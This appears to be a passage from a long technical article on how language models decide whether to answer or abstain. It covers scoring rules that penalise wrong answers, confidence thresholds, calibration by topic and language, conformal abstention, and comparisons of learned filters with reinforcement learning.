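Most tests score by accuracy, which is the case L = 0, where the threshold is also 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that popular leaderboards use or feature, and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a model grades other models' replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't solve the user's problem, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

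Developers also use these scores to choose training data and methods. A method that removes many errors and a few right answers lowers accuracy, so it appears to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much as long as the main tests still reward guessing.

### Facts that the training text left out

A model guesses even before anyone has scored it on a test. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a newly trained model will be wrong about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. The limit is roughly the share of these facts that appear in the training text exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be wrong about birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

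Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts don't appear at all, not because a single mention is hard to learn. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species so far, should expect about a one-in-five chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues adapts this estimate, known as Good–Turing, to text in which some replies are abstentions. A model has no information about a birthday absent from its training data, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Any date the model gives will almost certainly be wrong.

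In full, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share that state a fact found in no other example, and w is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. With a billion examples, the two middle terms lower a limit of 20% by about one percentage point. With a million, they lower it by 12 points, so the simple version holds only for large amounts of text.

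The last term, d, measures how far the model's output departs from the statistics of its training text, and a large d allows fewer errors. A model that abstained on every birthday it hadn't seen would make none of these errors, but it would abstain far more often than the text does, so d would be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated, in the narrow sense that its output doesn't match the statistics of the text. Its confidence in its answers could still exactly match how often they are right.

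They also describe a learner that nearly reaches the limit. It memorizes every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses at random for the rest. For birthdays, its recall rate is 1 for those it has seen and 1/365 for the others, so its knowledge boundary is perfectly sharp. Any threshold between those two rates would remove all its errors, along with a few lucky guesses.

Real models do worse than this learner. Gu and colleagues trained a small model on invented biographies, and it stored almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Real models therefore get many facts wrong that were in their training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of references to books and articles. Although most publications appear in several places, models are notorious for inventing references, perhaps because a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database.

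### Stating the penalty in the question

Asking a model to answer only if it knows doesn't specify how confident it must be to answer. In an earlier version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues call a question that includes its own scoring rule an *open rubric*. The prompt can specify that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The two rules give the same incentives, because subtracting t (here 0.75) from every score on the second scale and dividing by 1 − t produces the first.

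An open rubric also makes comparisons between models fairer. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini without stating a scoring rule, GPT-5-mini again scored lower, at 16.0% against 20.6%, and declined 63.2% of the questions. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its earlier score was lower because it had declined so many questions. With the new prompt, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about six more right. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the new ones were right, so declining those questions was the better choice for any penalty for a wrong answer above roughly a tenth of a point.

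The main case study, run in early 2026, used four of the strongest models then available. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer watching the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The figures below are average scores per question, without and with this check.

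| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer judging by accuracy would reject the check for all four models, and one using open rubrics would adopt it for all four. The middle column is slightly misleading because its small gains come from choosing between answers and don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy. There is no reason to abstain when L = 0, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt for picking the better of the two answers. The gains at L = 1 do come from abstaining.

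The models also answered at thresholds of 75% and 90%. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so the instruction had some effect. But without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which is worse than they would have done by declining every question.

If a model answers a share k of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its average score is k(a − t)/(1 − t), which is negative exactly when a is below t. The negative scores therefore mean that each model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered at L = 3, and on less than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model overestimates its chances or estimates them well and fails to apply the rule.

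Gemini 3 Pro, at least, could have scored much higher with information it already had. With no rule stated, its scores imply about 28% wrong answers without the check and 9% with it. At L = 3, its checked answers would have scored about 61 − (3 × 9) = 34 points per 100 questions, whereas it scored below zero when told the rule.

### One hundred questions at 75%

How much a threshold helps depends on the kind of boundary a model has. The example below compares three invented models, each given 100 questions with L = 3 and following the 75% rule exactly.

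| The model's knowledge | True chance of being right | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, with accurate confidence | 98% on 60 questions, 2% on 40 | 60 | 58.8 | 1.2 | 55.2 |
| Graded, with accurate confidence | Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 25 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Sharp, with 60% confidence on every question | 98% on 60 questions, 2% on 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

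The sharp model with accurate confidence makes the same choices whether the threshold is 5%, 50% or 95%, because its confidence on every question is either below 5% or above 95%. Its user therefore doesn't need to set the threshold precisely, though a wrong answer still has to be bad enough to justify some caution.

With graded knowledge, every change in the threshold changes which questions the model answers. At a threshold of 75%, it answers only a quarter of them, and penalties for wrong answers cancel more of the points it earns from right ones. Part of its lower score comes from knowing less, since it would get only 50 of the 100 questions right if it answered them all, while the sharp model would get about 60. But most of the difference comes from how the knowledge is distributed, because a sharp model with a 98% chance of being right on 50 questions and a 2% chance on the other 50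 would still score 46.

The model with 60% confidence on everything is almost perfectly calibrated, because its true average accuracy is 59.6%. It is also right to abstain on every question, given what it can detect, because answering them all would score about −62. Abstaining gives it a score of 0, although it knows enough to score 55. A model that half-knew every fact would also score 0, but no other policy would improve its score.

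Real models fall somewhere between having accurate confidence and having none, as does the hypothetical model that could only tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Under the 75% rule, that model gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, losing 3 points for each wrong answer, so it scores 40 − 30 = 10. If it could identify all 45 questions it would get right and answer only those, it would score 45.

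This helps explain OpenAI's remark that small models may find it easier to know their limits. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline every question in the language and score 0. A larger model that knows some Māori can score higher, but it has to work out how sure it is on each question and may misjudge those in the middle zone.

The scoring scale can hide differences between models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that when abstaining earns t, the room for improvement over always abstaining shrinks as t rises. Scored this way, the three models in the table get 88.8, 78.1 and 75 out of 100. The differences between them are a quarter of what they were, although each model's behavior is unchanged.

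### What a misplaced threshold costs

Nobody sets a threshold perfectly, so it matters how much a mistake costs. Take the graded model, and suppose it answers only above t + δ when the penalty implies t. It then declines all the questions with p between t and t + δ, each of which would have earned (p − t)/(1 − t) on average. Because p is spread evenly, the loss per question is the integral of that expression over the gap:

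loss = δ² / (2(1 − t))

A threshold that is too low by δ loses as many points as one that is too high by δ, because the extra questions the model answers lose as much as the questions skipped at the higher threshold would have earned. With t = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the loss is 2 points per 100 questions, so the model scores 10.5 instead of 12.5 whether its threshold is 65% or 85%. But it gives about six wrong answers at 65% and about one at 85%, so a user who suspects that the penalty is too low has a reason to prefer the higher threshold.

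The loss is small because answering and abstaining score nearly the same on questions near the threshold. At p = 0.76, answering is worth only 0.04 points more than abstaining. But doubling the slip quadruples the loss, because it affects twice as many questions and doubles the average loss on each. At δ = 0.25, the graded model loses all 12.5 points.

Using the wrong threshold loses a larger share of the score when the correct threshold, t, is high. The graded model can score at most (1 − t)/2 per question, and a threshold that is off by δ loses (δ/(1 − t))² of that maximum. An error of 10 percentage points loses 16% of it when the correct threshold is 75%, and 100% when it is 90%. A model that uses 80% when it should use 90% therefore does no better than one that never answers.

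The formula also relies on recall rates being evenly spread. If a model has a true chance of 70% on all 100 questions, lowering its threshold from 75% to 65% makes it answer every one and lose 20 points. The sharp model with 60% confidence on everything loses even more, since any threshold below 60% takes its score from 0 to about −62. A model whose confidence doesn't discriminate between what it knows and what it doesn't therefore loses the benefit of its knowledge when the threshold is right, and has no protection when the threshold is wrong. Such a model would gain far more from better discrimination than from a more precise threshold.

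A soft rule, under which the chance of answering rises gradually with confidence, can lower the score more than a misplaced threshold. If the graded model followed a curve centred exactly on 75%, with the softness of about 20 points that Kumaran and colleagues measured, it would score about −3 per 100 questions, which is worse than never answering. It would decline many questions it should answer, and answer too many on which it is usually wrong. With the same curve, the sharp model with accurate confidence would score 39, down from 55. These are worst-case scores, because some of that softness may be measurement error.

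### Who sets the threshold

The threshold depends on how the answer will be used, which the model usually has to guess. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym expansion with a made-up elevator capacity limit. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts, so even a model that followed stated thresholds perfectly would usually have to choose its own.

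Developers have mostly published a ranking of outcomes without numbers. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version gives only a vague order, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that order, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%.

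OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since then. The August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This standard covers reporting doubt but doesn't specify how much doubt should stop a model from answering.

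Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Among other criticisms, he wrote that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For abstention, the hard cases are those where the model's confidence is near the threshold.

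In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should act, Anthropic asked for calibrated uncertainty, again without giving a threshold. However, the "net score" it used for testing in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than the usual 0% but not right for every use.

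It seems sensible for a company to set a default abstention threshold and let developers and users change it. A developer building a tool for pharmacists knows more about how much harm an error would do than the company that trained the model, and somebody brainstorming quiz questions may want to hear the guesses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished rules that nobody can override from defaults that users or developers can, and a threshold belongs among the defaults.

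A default threshold has to serve people with different stakes. It should be based on their average penalty, not their average threshold, because the expected score is linear in the penalty L. Suppose half of the people asking a question would lose 1 point from a wrong answer and the other half would lose 9. Their thresholds are 50% and 90%, for an average of 70%, but their average penalty of 5 gives a threshold of 5/6, or 83%. A minority with a lot to lose can therefore justify a cautious default for everyone, unless the model can find out who is asking.

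Somebody choosing a model before knowing its uses could instead test it at every threshold. Suppose that abstaining earns t, and write c for the model's confidence and y for the outcome, 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model answers at every threshold below c and abstains at the rest. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

cy + (1 − c²)/2 = (1 + y)/2 − (c − y)²/2

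The last term is half the squared difference between confidence and outcome, and the Brier score is the average of that squared difference. So if two models get the same questions right, the one with the better Brier score also does better on average across thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes the more general result that scores that reward honest probabilities, including the Brier score, are mixtures of threshold scores with different weights on each threshold.

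### Errors that do different amounts of harm

A single penalty counts all wrong answers as equally bad, although some do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study. Even wrong answers to the same question may range from inconvenient to dangerous.

The rule can accommodate this if L is calculated for each question as the average harm of the wrong answers, weighted by how likely each mistake is. Say a model is 80% sure that an elevator can hold ten people. If the real limit is twelve, the mistake is a nuisance, with a penalty of 0.5. If the limit is eight, the penalty is 20. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the average penalty is about 10 and the threshold is 91%, so the model should abstain. If the limit is twelve in 19 out of 20 cases where the model is wrong, the average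 penalty is about 1.5 and the threshold is 60%, so it should answer.

Under this reply, the model has to estimate the harm of its mistakes as well as their probability. Kalai and colleagues accept that judging harm is difficult, but the estimate can be rough. If the true penalty is 3 and the graded model uses 6, its threshold rises to 86% and it loses about 2 of its 12.5 points. If it uses 1.5, its threshold falls to 60% and it loses 4.5 points.

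Larger errors in the assumed penalty do more harm when it is too low than when it is too high, because excess caution can lose a model only the points it would otherwise have earned. With an assumed penalty of 30, a model answers very few questions and scores about 3. With 0.3, it answers more than three-quarters of them and scores about −41. This is a good reason to set the threshold a little high when the stakes are unclear.

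A deeper version of the objection is that some harms shouldn't be traded against convenience at any rate, and that no number of correct answers could make up for a fatal error. This may justify separate rules for a few dangerous subjects, but it doesn't work as a general objection to thresholds, because any model that answers some uncertain questions and declines others is already trading errors against correct answers. Leaving the threshold out of the published rules makes the rate of that trade harder to see.

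A choice between giving the best guess and abstaining can also exclude the safest useful reply. In the elevator example, that reply may be "at least eight, but check the sign", which a score with only three outcomes doesn't cover.

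## Calibration across topics and thresholds applied outside the model

A separate program can apply the confidence threshold instead of the model. The model answers every question, and the program estimates the chance that each answer is right and replaces those below the threshold with "I don't know". Because the program compares each estimate with the threshold exactly, it avoids the soft rule that Kumaran and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. But its estimates can still be wrong for every topic even if they are right on average.

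### One confidence for two kinds of question

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about popular subjects and 100 about obscure ones, with 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 95 of the popular questions right and 65 of the obscure ones. Its total is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 15 percentage points too low on popular subjects and 15 too high on obscure ones. The table shows its scores at two thresholds, which imply penalties of 3 points and about 5.7 points for a wrong answer.

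| Threshold | Confidence | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% on everything | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 95% on popular, 65% on obscure | 100 | 95 | 5 | 80 |
| 85% | 80% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 95% on popular, 65% on obscure | 100 | 95 | 5 | 67 |

If every answer has the same confidence, a threshold of 75% lets through 35 errors about obscure subjects, which halves the score, and a threshold of 85% withholds 95 right answers about popular subjects. Giving the two groups separate confidences also raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73, even though confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

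### Calibration within groups

The remedy is to require calibration in each group separately. For every group g and every confidence c,

P(answer is right | confidence is c, question is in g) = c

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. To show why it matters, they describe a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis. "Multicalibration" means the condition holds for many groups at once, including overlapping ones. For instance, a question about medical regulations belongs to both medicine and law.

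Because the groups overlap, correcting the confidences for medicine may make those for law less accurate. The standard algorithm therefore corrects one combination of group and confidence level at a time. It finds the combination that contributes the most error, moves the confidence there to the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group's error is within a set tolerance.

Calibrating within each topic takes far more labelled data than calibrating on average. With 40 topics and ten confidence levels there are 400 combinations, and estimating an accuracy of around 75% to within ten points takes about 72 labelled answers. That comes to nearly 29,000 answers if the topics don't overlap and the answers are evenly spread, compared with 720 for calibration on average. With less data, the algorithm fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce the problem by pooling all the answers at or below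 a given confidence, instead of using only those at that exact level.

An abstention rule needs fewer answers, because it only has to place each combination above or below the threshold. A few dozen answers are enough to show that a topic where the model is right 95% of the time is above 75%. Topics close to 75% need many more, but putting them on the wrong side does little harm.

Smaller groups of questions give finer confidence estimates. In the limit, each question is its own group, and the correct confidence is the rate at which the model recalls the answer. Measuring that rate requires knowing the answer to every question, which makes a filter pointless. Any workable grouping therefore hides some differences between questions, and a group with a correct confidence of 65% may still mix facts the model knows firmly with facts it doesn't know.

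### Differences by topic, popularity and language

Real models show gaps at least as large as the one in the example. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using P(True) as its confidence. They grouped questions into topics by similarity of wording and measured the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each topic. On PopQA, a test of facts about subjects of varying popularity, recalibrating over all questions together left a squared gap of 0.436 in the worst topic, equivalent to an error of 66 percentage points. Recalibrating by topic reduced it to 0.090, or 30 points. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, since the smallest topics had only about 40 test questions split across ten confidence levels.

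Errors can also cancel out within a topic. Among computer-security questions with topic-calibrated confidences of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76% and the accuracy 75%. But the model was right only 50% of the time when its written reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, and 91% of the time otherwise. These figures imply 34 answers of the first kind and 53 of the second. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, giving all 87 answers would lose a point, while giving only the 53 would earn 33. Adding groups based on the reasoning text cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone. The smallest gain was on PopQA, the only one of the four tests where topic was more useful than reasoning.

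The popularity of the answer matters as well as that of the subject. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all from 2024 or earlier, who directed films, who sang songs and where basketball players were born. In the results they show for ChatGPT, roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were better known than the right one, as when a model names a famous director for a film it doesn't know. Average confidence in wrong answers across the models was 77%. For films and songs, this confidence was higher when the wrong answer and the subject often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

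*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a more extreme case with multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence was between 54% and 59% whether they chose an obscure name or a famous one, but their accuracy was 45% for obscure choices and 3% for famous ones. Since 3% is far worse than guessing, the famous names were presumably mostly wrong options, so ordinary questions should show a smaller gap. Still, a model may be more reliable on famous subjects but less reliable when its answer is a famous name, and grouping questions by subject alone would miss the second effect.

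Calibration also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration is worse in languages with little training text and in those unlike English, and that multilingual calibration examples partly help. Machine-translated tests may understate the problem, because *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that machine-translated questions were easier for models than human translations of the same questions.

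Recalibrating by language has limited benefit when a model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, for four models in languages with little training text. A filter with correct confidences for those languages would decline nearly every question.

### Recalibration and ranking

Most recalibration methods take a confidence score and map it to a new value, using a set of answers marked correct or incorrect. Let z be the raw score, such as the difference between the logits of "True" and "False" that determines P(True), and let σ be the function that turns it into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

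*Temperature scaling*, which Kumaran and colleagues applied to their models, divides the score by a constant T, giving σ(z/T). T is fitted to data and is separate from the temperature that controls randomness in sampling. A lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88% before scaling and 73% with T = 2. The method pulls overconfident estimates towards 50% but can't move them past it, so it can't fix a model that is 60% confident and right 20% of the time.

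*Logistic recalibration*, also called Platt scaling, uses σ(αz + β). The extra constant β shifts every score up or down, which solves that problem. *Isotonic regression* uses no fixed formula and instead fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the data. It can correct more complicated patterns of error, but needs more data to do so reliably.

Temperature scaling of a single score and logistic recalibration with a positive α keep answers in the same order of confidence. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order. Temperature scaling can reorder answers when it acts on several options at once, because the result then also depends on the other options' scores. Ni and colleagues compared all three methods, starting from token probability. They averaged their results over the models and three sets of questions, balancing right and wrong answers where one kind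 was much more common.

| Method | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.204 | 0.839 |
| Logistic | 0.105 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic | 0.038 | 0.837 |
| Confidence plus co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.877 |

The last row comes from a small neural network that also received the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both the subject and the model's answer. The same network without that number had an AUROC of 0.840, so the improvement came from the new information. Recalibration by group can also improve discrimination by giving the filter information about the question that the original score left out.

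A low calibration error can be a poor reason to choose a signal. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), the two signals with the lowest error on PopQA, 0.05, had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.61 for ordinary chat models. Token probability had an error of 0.41 but an AUROC of 0.83.

Someone who only needs to filter out unreliable answers can skip recalibration and choose a cut-off on the raw confidence score. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this on 14 chat models with multiple-choice questions. The models were consistently overconfident, but 20 questions with known answers were enough to find a cut-off that substantially improved their test results when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1 or 2 points. More accurate models were also better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83,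 but they were not significantly better calibrated.

### Conformal abstention

A threshold chosen on a sample of questions may do worse on the next ones by bad luck. *Conformal abstention* allows for this and comes with a guarantee. One simple version works as follows. Take n marked questions and a tolerated error rate α, and for each possible threshold count the wrong answers that the filter would release. Then choose the lowest threshold at which

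(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 questions and a tolerance of 5%, the filter may release up to 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5%. The 1 added to the 49 accounts for the possibility that the next question could be another error. This guarantees that the chance of releasing a wrong answer to the next question is at most 5%, averaged over the possible samples and questions. The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the confidence is, but the filter will abstain often if the confidence is a poor signal of correctness.

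Terven and colleagues point out that this rate counts errors as a share of all questions, not of the answers a user sees. If the filter answers only 20% of questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong, a quarter of its answers are wrong. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, describe other methods that limit the error rate among the answers given.

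The guarantee also requires the marked questions and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. This holds if one pool of questions is shuffled and some are set aside, but not if the marked questions are trivia collected in spring and the new one is whatever a user asks in autumn.

In the example at the start, with equal numbers of popular and obscure questions, a filter with a tolerance of 21% would let the model answer everything, since its error rate is 20%. If nine out of ten questions are later about obscure subjects, 32% of the answers will be wrong, even though the model's accuracy on each kind hasn't changed. Even before the change, 35% of the answers about obscure subjects were wrong, which didn't violate the guarantee because it covers only the average error rate. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method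 can give an exact guarantee for each kind of input without making assumptions about the data.

If only the mix of questions has changed and the new mix is known, reweighting the marked questions can repair the guarantee. Here each obscure question would count 1.8 times and each popular one 0.2 times. The measured error rate would then be 32%, and the filter would stop the model from answering. Reweighting won't help if the model behaves differently. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) argues that changing the settings a model runs with is enough to invalidate the guarantee, even on identical questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related filter, which removes doubtful claims from longer replies, and found it was not robust when the claims used to set it up came from a different source.

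Lee and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold continually as users mark answers with a thumbs up or down. Each mark helps evaluate many thresholds, because every threshold below an answer's confidence would have released the same answer. They prove that the error rate among answers exceeds its target by an amount that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, even if the questions change in the worst possible way. The proof assumes accurate feedback, but someone asking for an obscure founding date usually can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

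### A learned filter for Qwen3-14B

Terven and colleagues make the most direct comparison between filtering and training the model itself. They used Qwen3-14B and 2,000 training questions from TriviaQA. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned 0, which gives the same incentives as a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one.

Their baseline filter used the original model's P(True), with logistic recalibration on 500 other questions. For the learned filter, which they call a selector, they had the original model produce four answers to each training question, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict, from the question and a proposed answer, whether the answer was right. They recalibrated this copy on the same 500 questions. The original model wrote the answers in both cases, so only the decision to release them differed.

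They also trained the model to abstain by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring replies more likely. They tried four variants, with training thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. The table gives averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%, which those runs had never used. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into Google, and none of the methods used it for training or calibration. Scores are per 100 questions.

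| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Errors among answers | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| P(True), not recalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.9 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
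| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the recalibrated P(True) filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The two improvements come largely from different thresholds. At 65%, both filters released answers to about 40% of the questions, but 16% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the P(True) filter's. At 85%, the P(True) filter released two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released 21%, of which 11% were wrong. Recalibration had made P(True)'s confidences more accurate, but almost none of them were then above 85%.

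The selector's advantage came from better ranking. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True) both before and after recalibration. The logistic method's score didn't improve when the team gave it the labels from all 8,000 training answers, so extra labels alone don't explain the difference.

The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. Each of the three changes the team tested helped on average, but not in every run. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only about two points, whether or not the reward had depended on the stated threshold, possibly because this kind of training compares several replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model gets a direct signal about the threshold only when some replies abstain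 and others don't. The 12 runs took nearly 24 hours, compared with less than two for training the three selectors, though the training budgets weren't matched.

On NQ-Open, every method did worse than declining all the questions, partly because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 replies with help from ChatGPT and found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting the grades for only the reviewed replies raised the selector's score from −1.2 to −0.4, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

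### Moving a threshold to other questions

A threshold can work reliably on questions like those used to set it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a probe to estimate, at each token of a mathematical solution, the chance that the final answer would be right, and stopped the model when the estimate fell below a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out problems to give a chosen abstention rate, and the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the chosen one on average.

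That is an easier target than an error rate. When Phi-3, one of the models Davidov and colleagues tested, abstained on 90% of grade-school problems, about 1% of the remaining answers were wrong. When it abstained on 90% of competition problems, 36% were wrong. The probe's ranking still carried over well from one set of problems to the other, and Davidov and colleagues note that recalibration that preserves the ranking does not change accuracy at a fixed abstention rate.

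On factual questions, too, the ranking transfers to a new set of questions better than the probabilities do. When Ni and colleagues applied a recalibration from one set of questions to another, the AUROC fell only from 0.835 to 0.828, but the calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.137. Fedorova and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-8B on each of four tests and measured the Brier score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

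| Recalibrated on | Model's accuracy there | Brier score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.137 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.142 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.195 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.439 |
| Not recalibrated | – | 0.233 |

The result was worse the further the accuracy on the first test was from 83%, and recalibrating on PopQA was much worse than not recalibrating. Using only groups based on the model's reasoning lowered the PopQA figure to 0.240, perhaps because hesitation means much the same thing in any subject.

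This pattern arises because harder questions lower the odds that an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence score. The odds given the score are those initial odds multiplied by the ratio of how often right answers get that score to how often wrong ones do, so they fall too, even if the ratio stays the same.

The results of Terven and colleagues allow a rough check. With only the threshold in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's answers were right 57% of the time on TriviaQA and 26% on NQ-Open, so the starting odds fell from 1.33 to 0.35, a factor of 3.8. A confidence of 85% means odds of 5.7, and dividing by 3.8 gives odds of 1.5, or about 60%. The selector's NQ-Open answers above its 85% threshold were right 66% of the time. By the same calculation, the selector would need a threshold of about 92% on its old scale to follow a 75% rule on NQ-Open.

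A developer could make this correction by changing only β in the logistic formula, and 100 marked questions are enough to estimate an accuracy of 26% to within about nine points. The correction would fail if the model's confidence in its wrong answers also differed on the new questions. That could well happen when the questions move from obscure people to famous ones, because Cheang and colleagues found that errors about famous people more often look like real recall.

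## Getting a model to follow a threshold by instruction or training

A filter outside the model needs an extra query for every answer and a set of marked questions similar to those users will ask. It would be simpler to state the threshold in the prompt, or train the model to apply it, and let the model decide which questions to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed a stated threshold only loosely. Smaller open models hardly follow it, and training has so far only partly helped.

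### What following a threshold involves

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the independent researcher Dongsun Moon describes what a model needs to follow a rule such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure". Declining must be a reply the model will actually give, and the model must compare the threshold with a probability that its answer is correct. That probability must be informative, or the model may follow the rule perfectly without any benefit.

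A model's abstention rate shows only that it can decline to answer. Comparing its decisions at several thresholds is a better test of whether it follows them. If stating a threshold doesn't change the model's confidence, a model that follows the threshold will never have higher coverage at a higher threshold, and will never answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%. These checks can show that a model isn't following the threshold, but they can't show that it is, because a model that declines every question passes both.

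Moon ran these checks on 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: the released versions of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, and two earlier training stages of each. The prompts used the version of Kalai and colleagues' open rubric that gives partial credit for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 short factual questions, and includes two other models that Moon tested.

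| Model | 50% | 75% | 90% | 50%, reply named | 75%, reply named | 90%, reply named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
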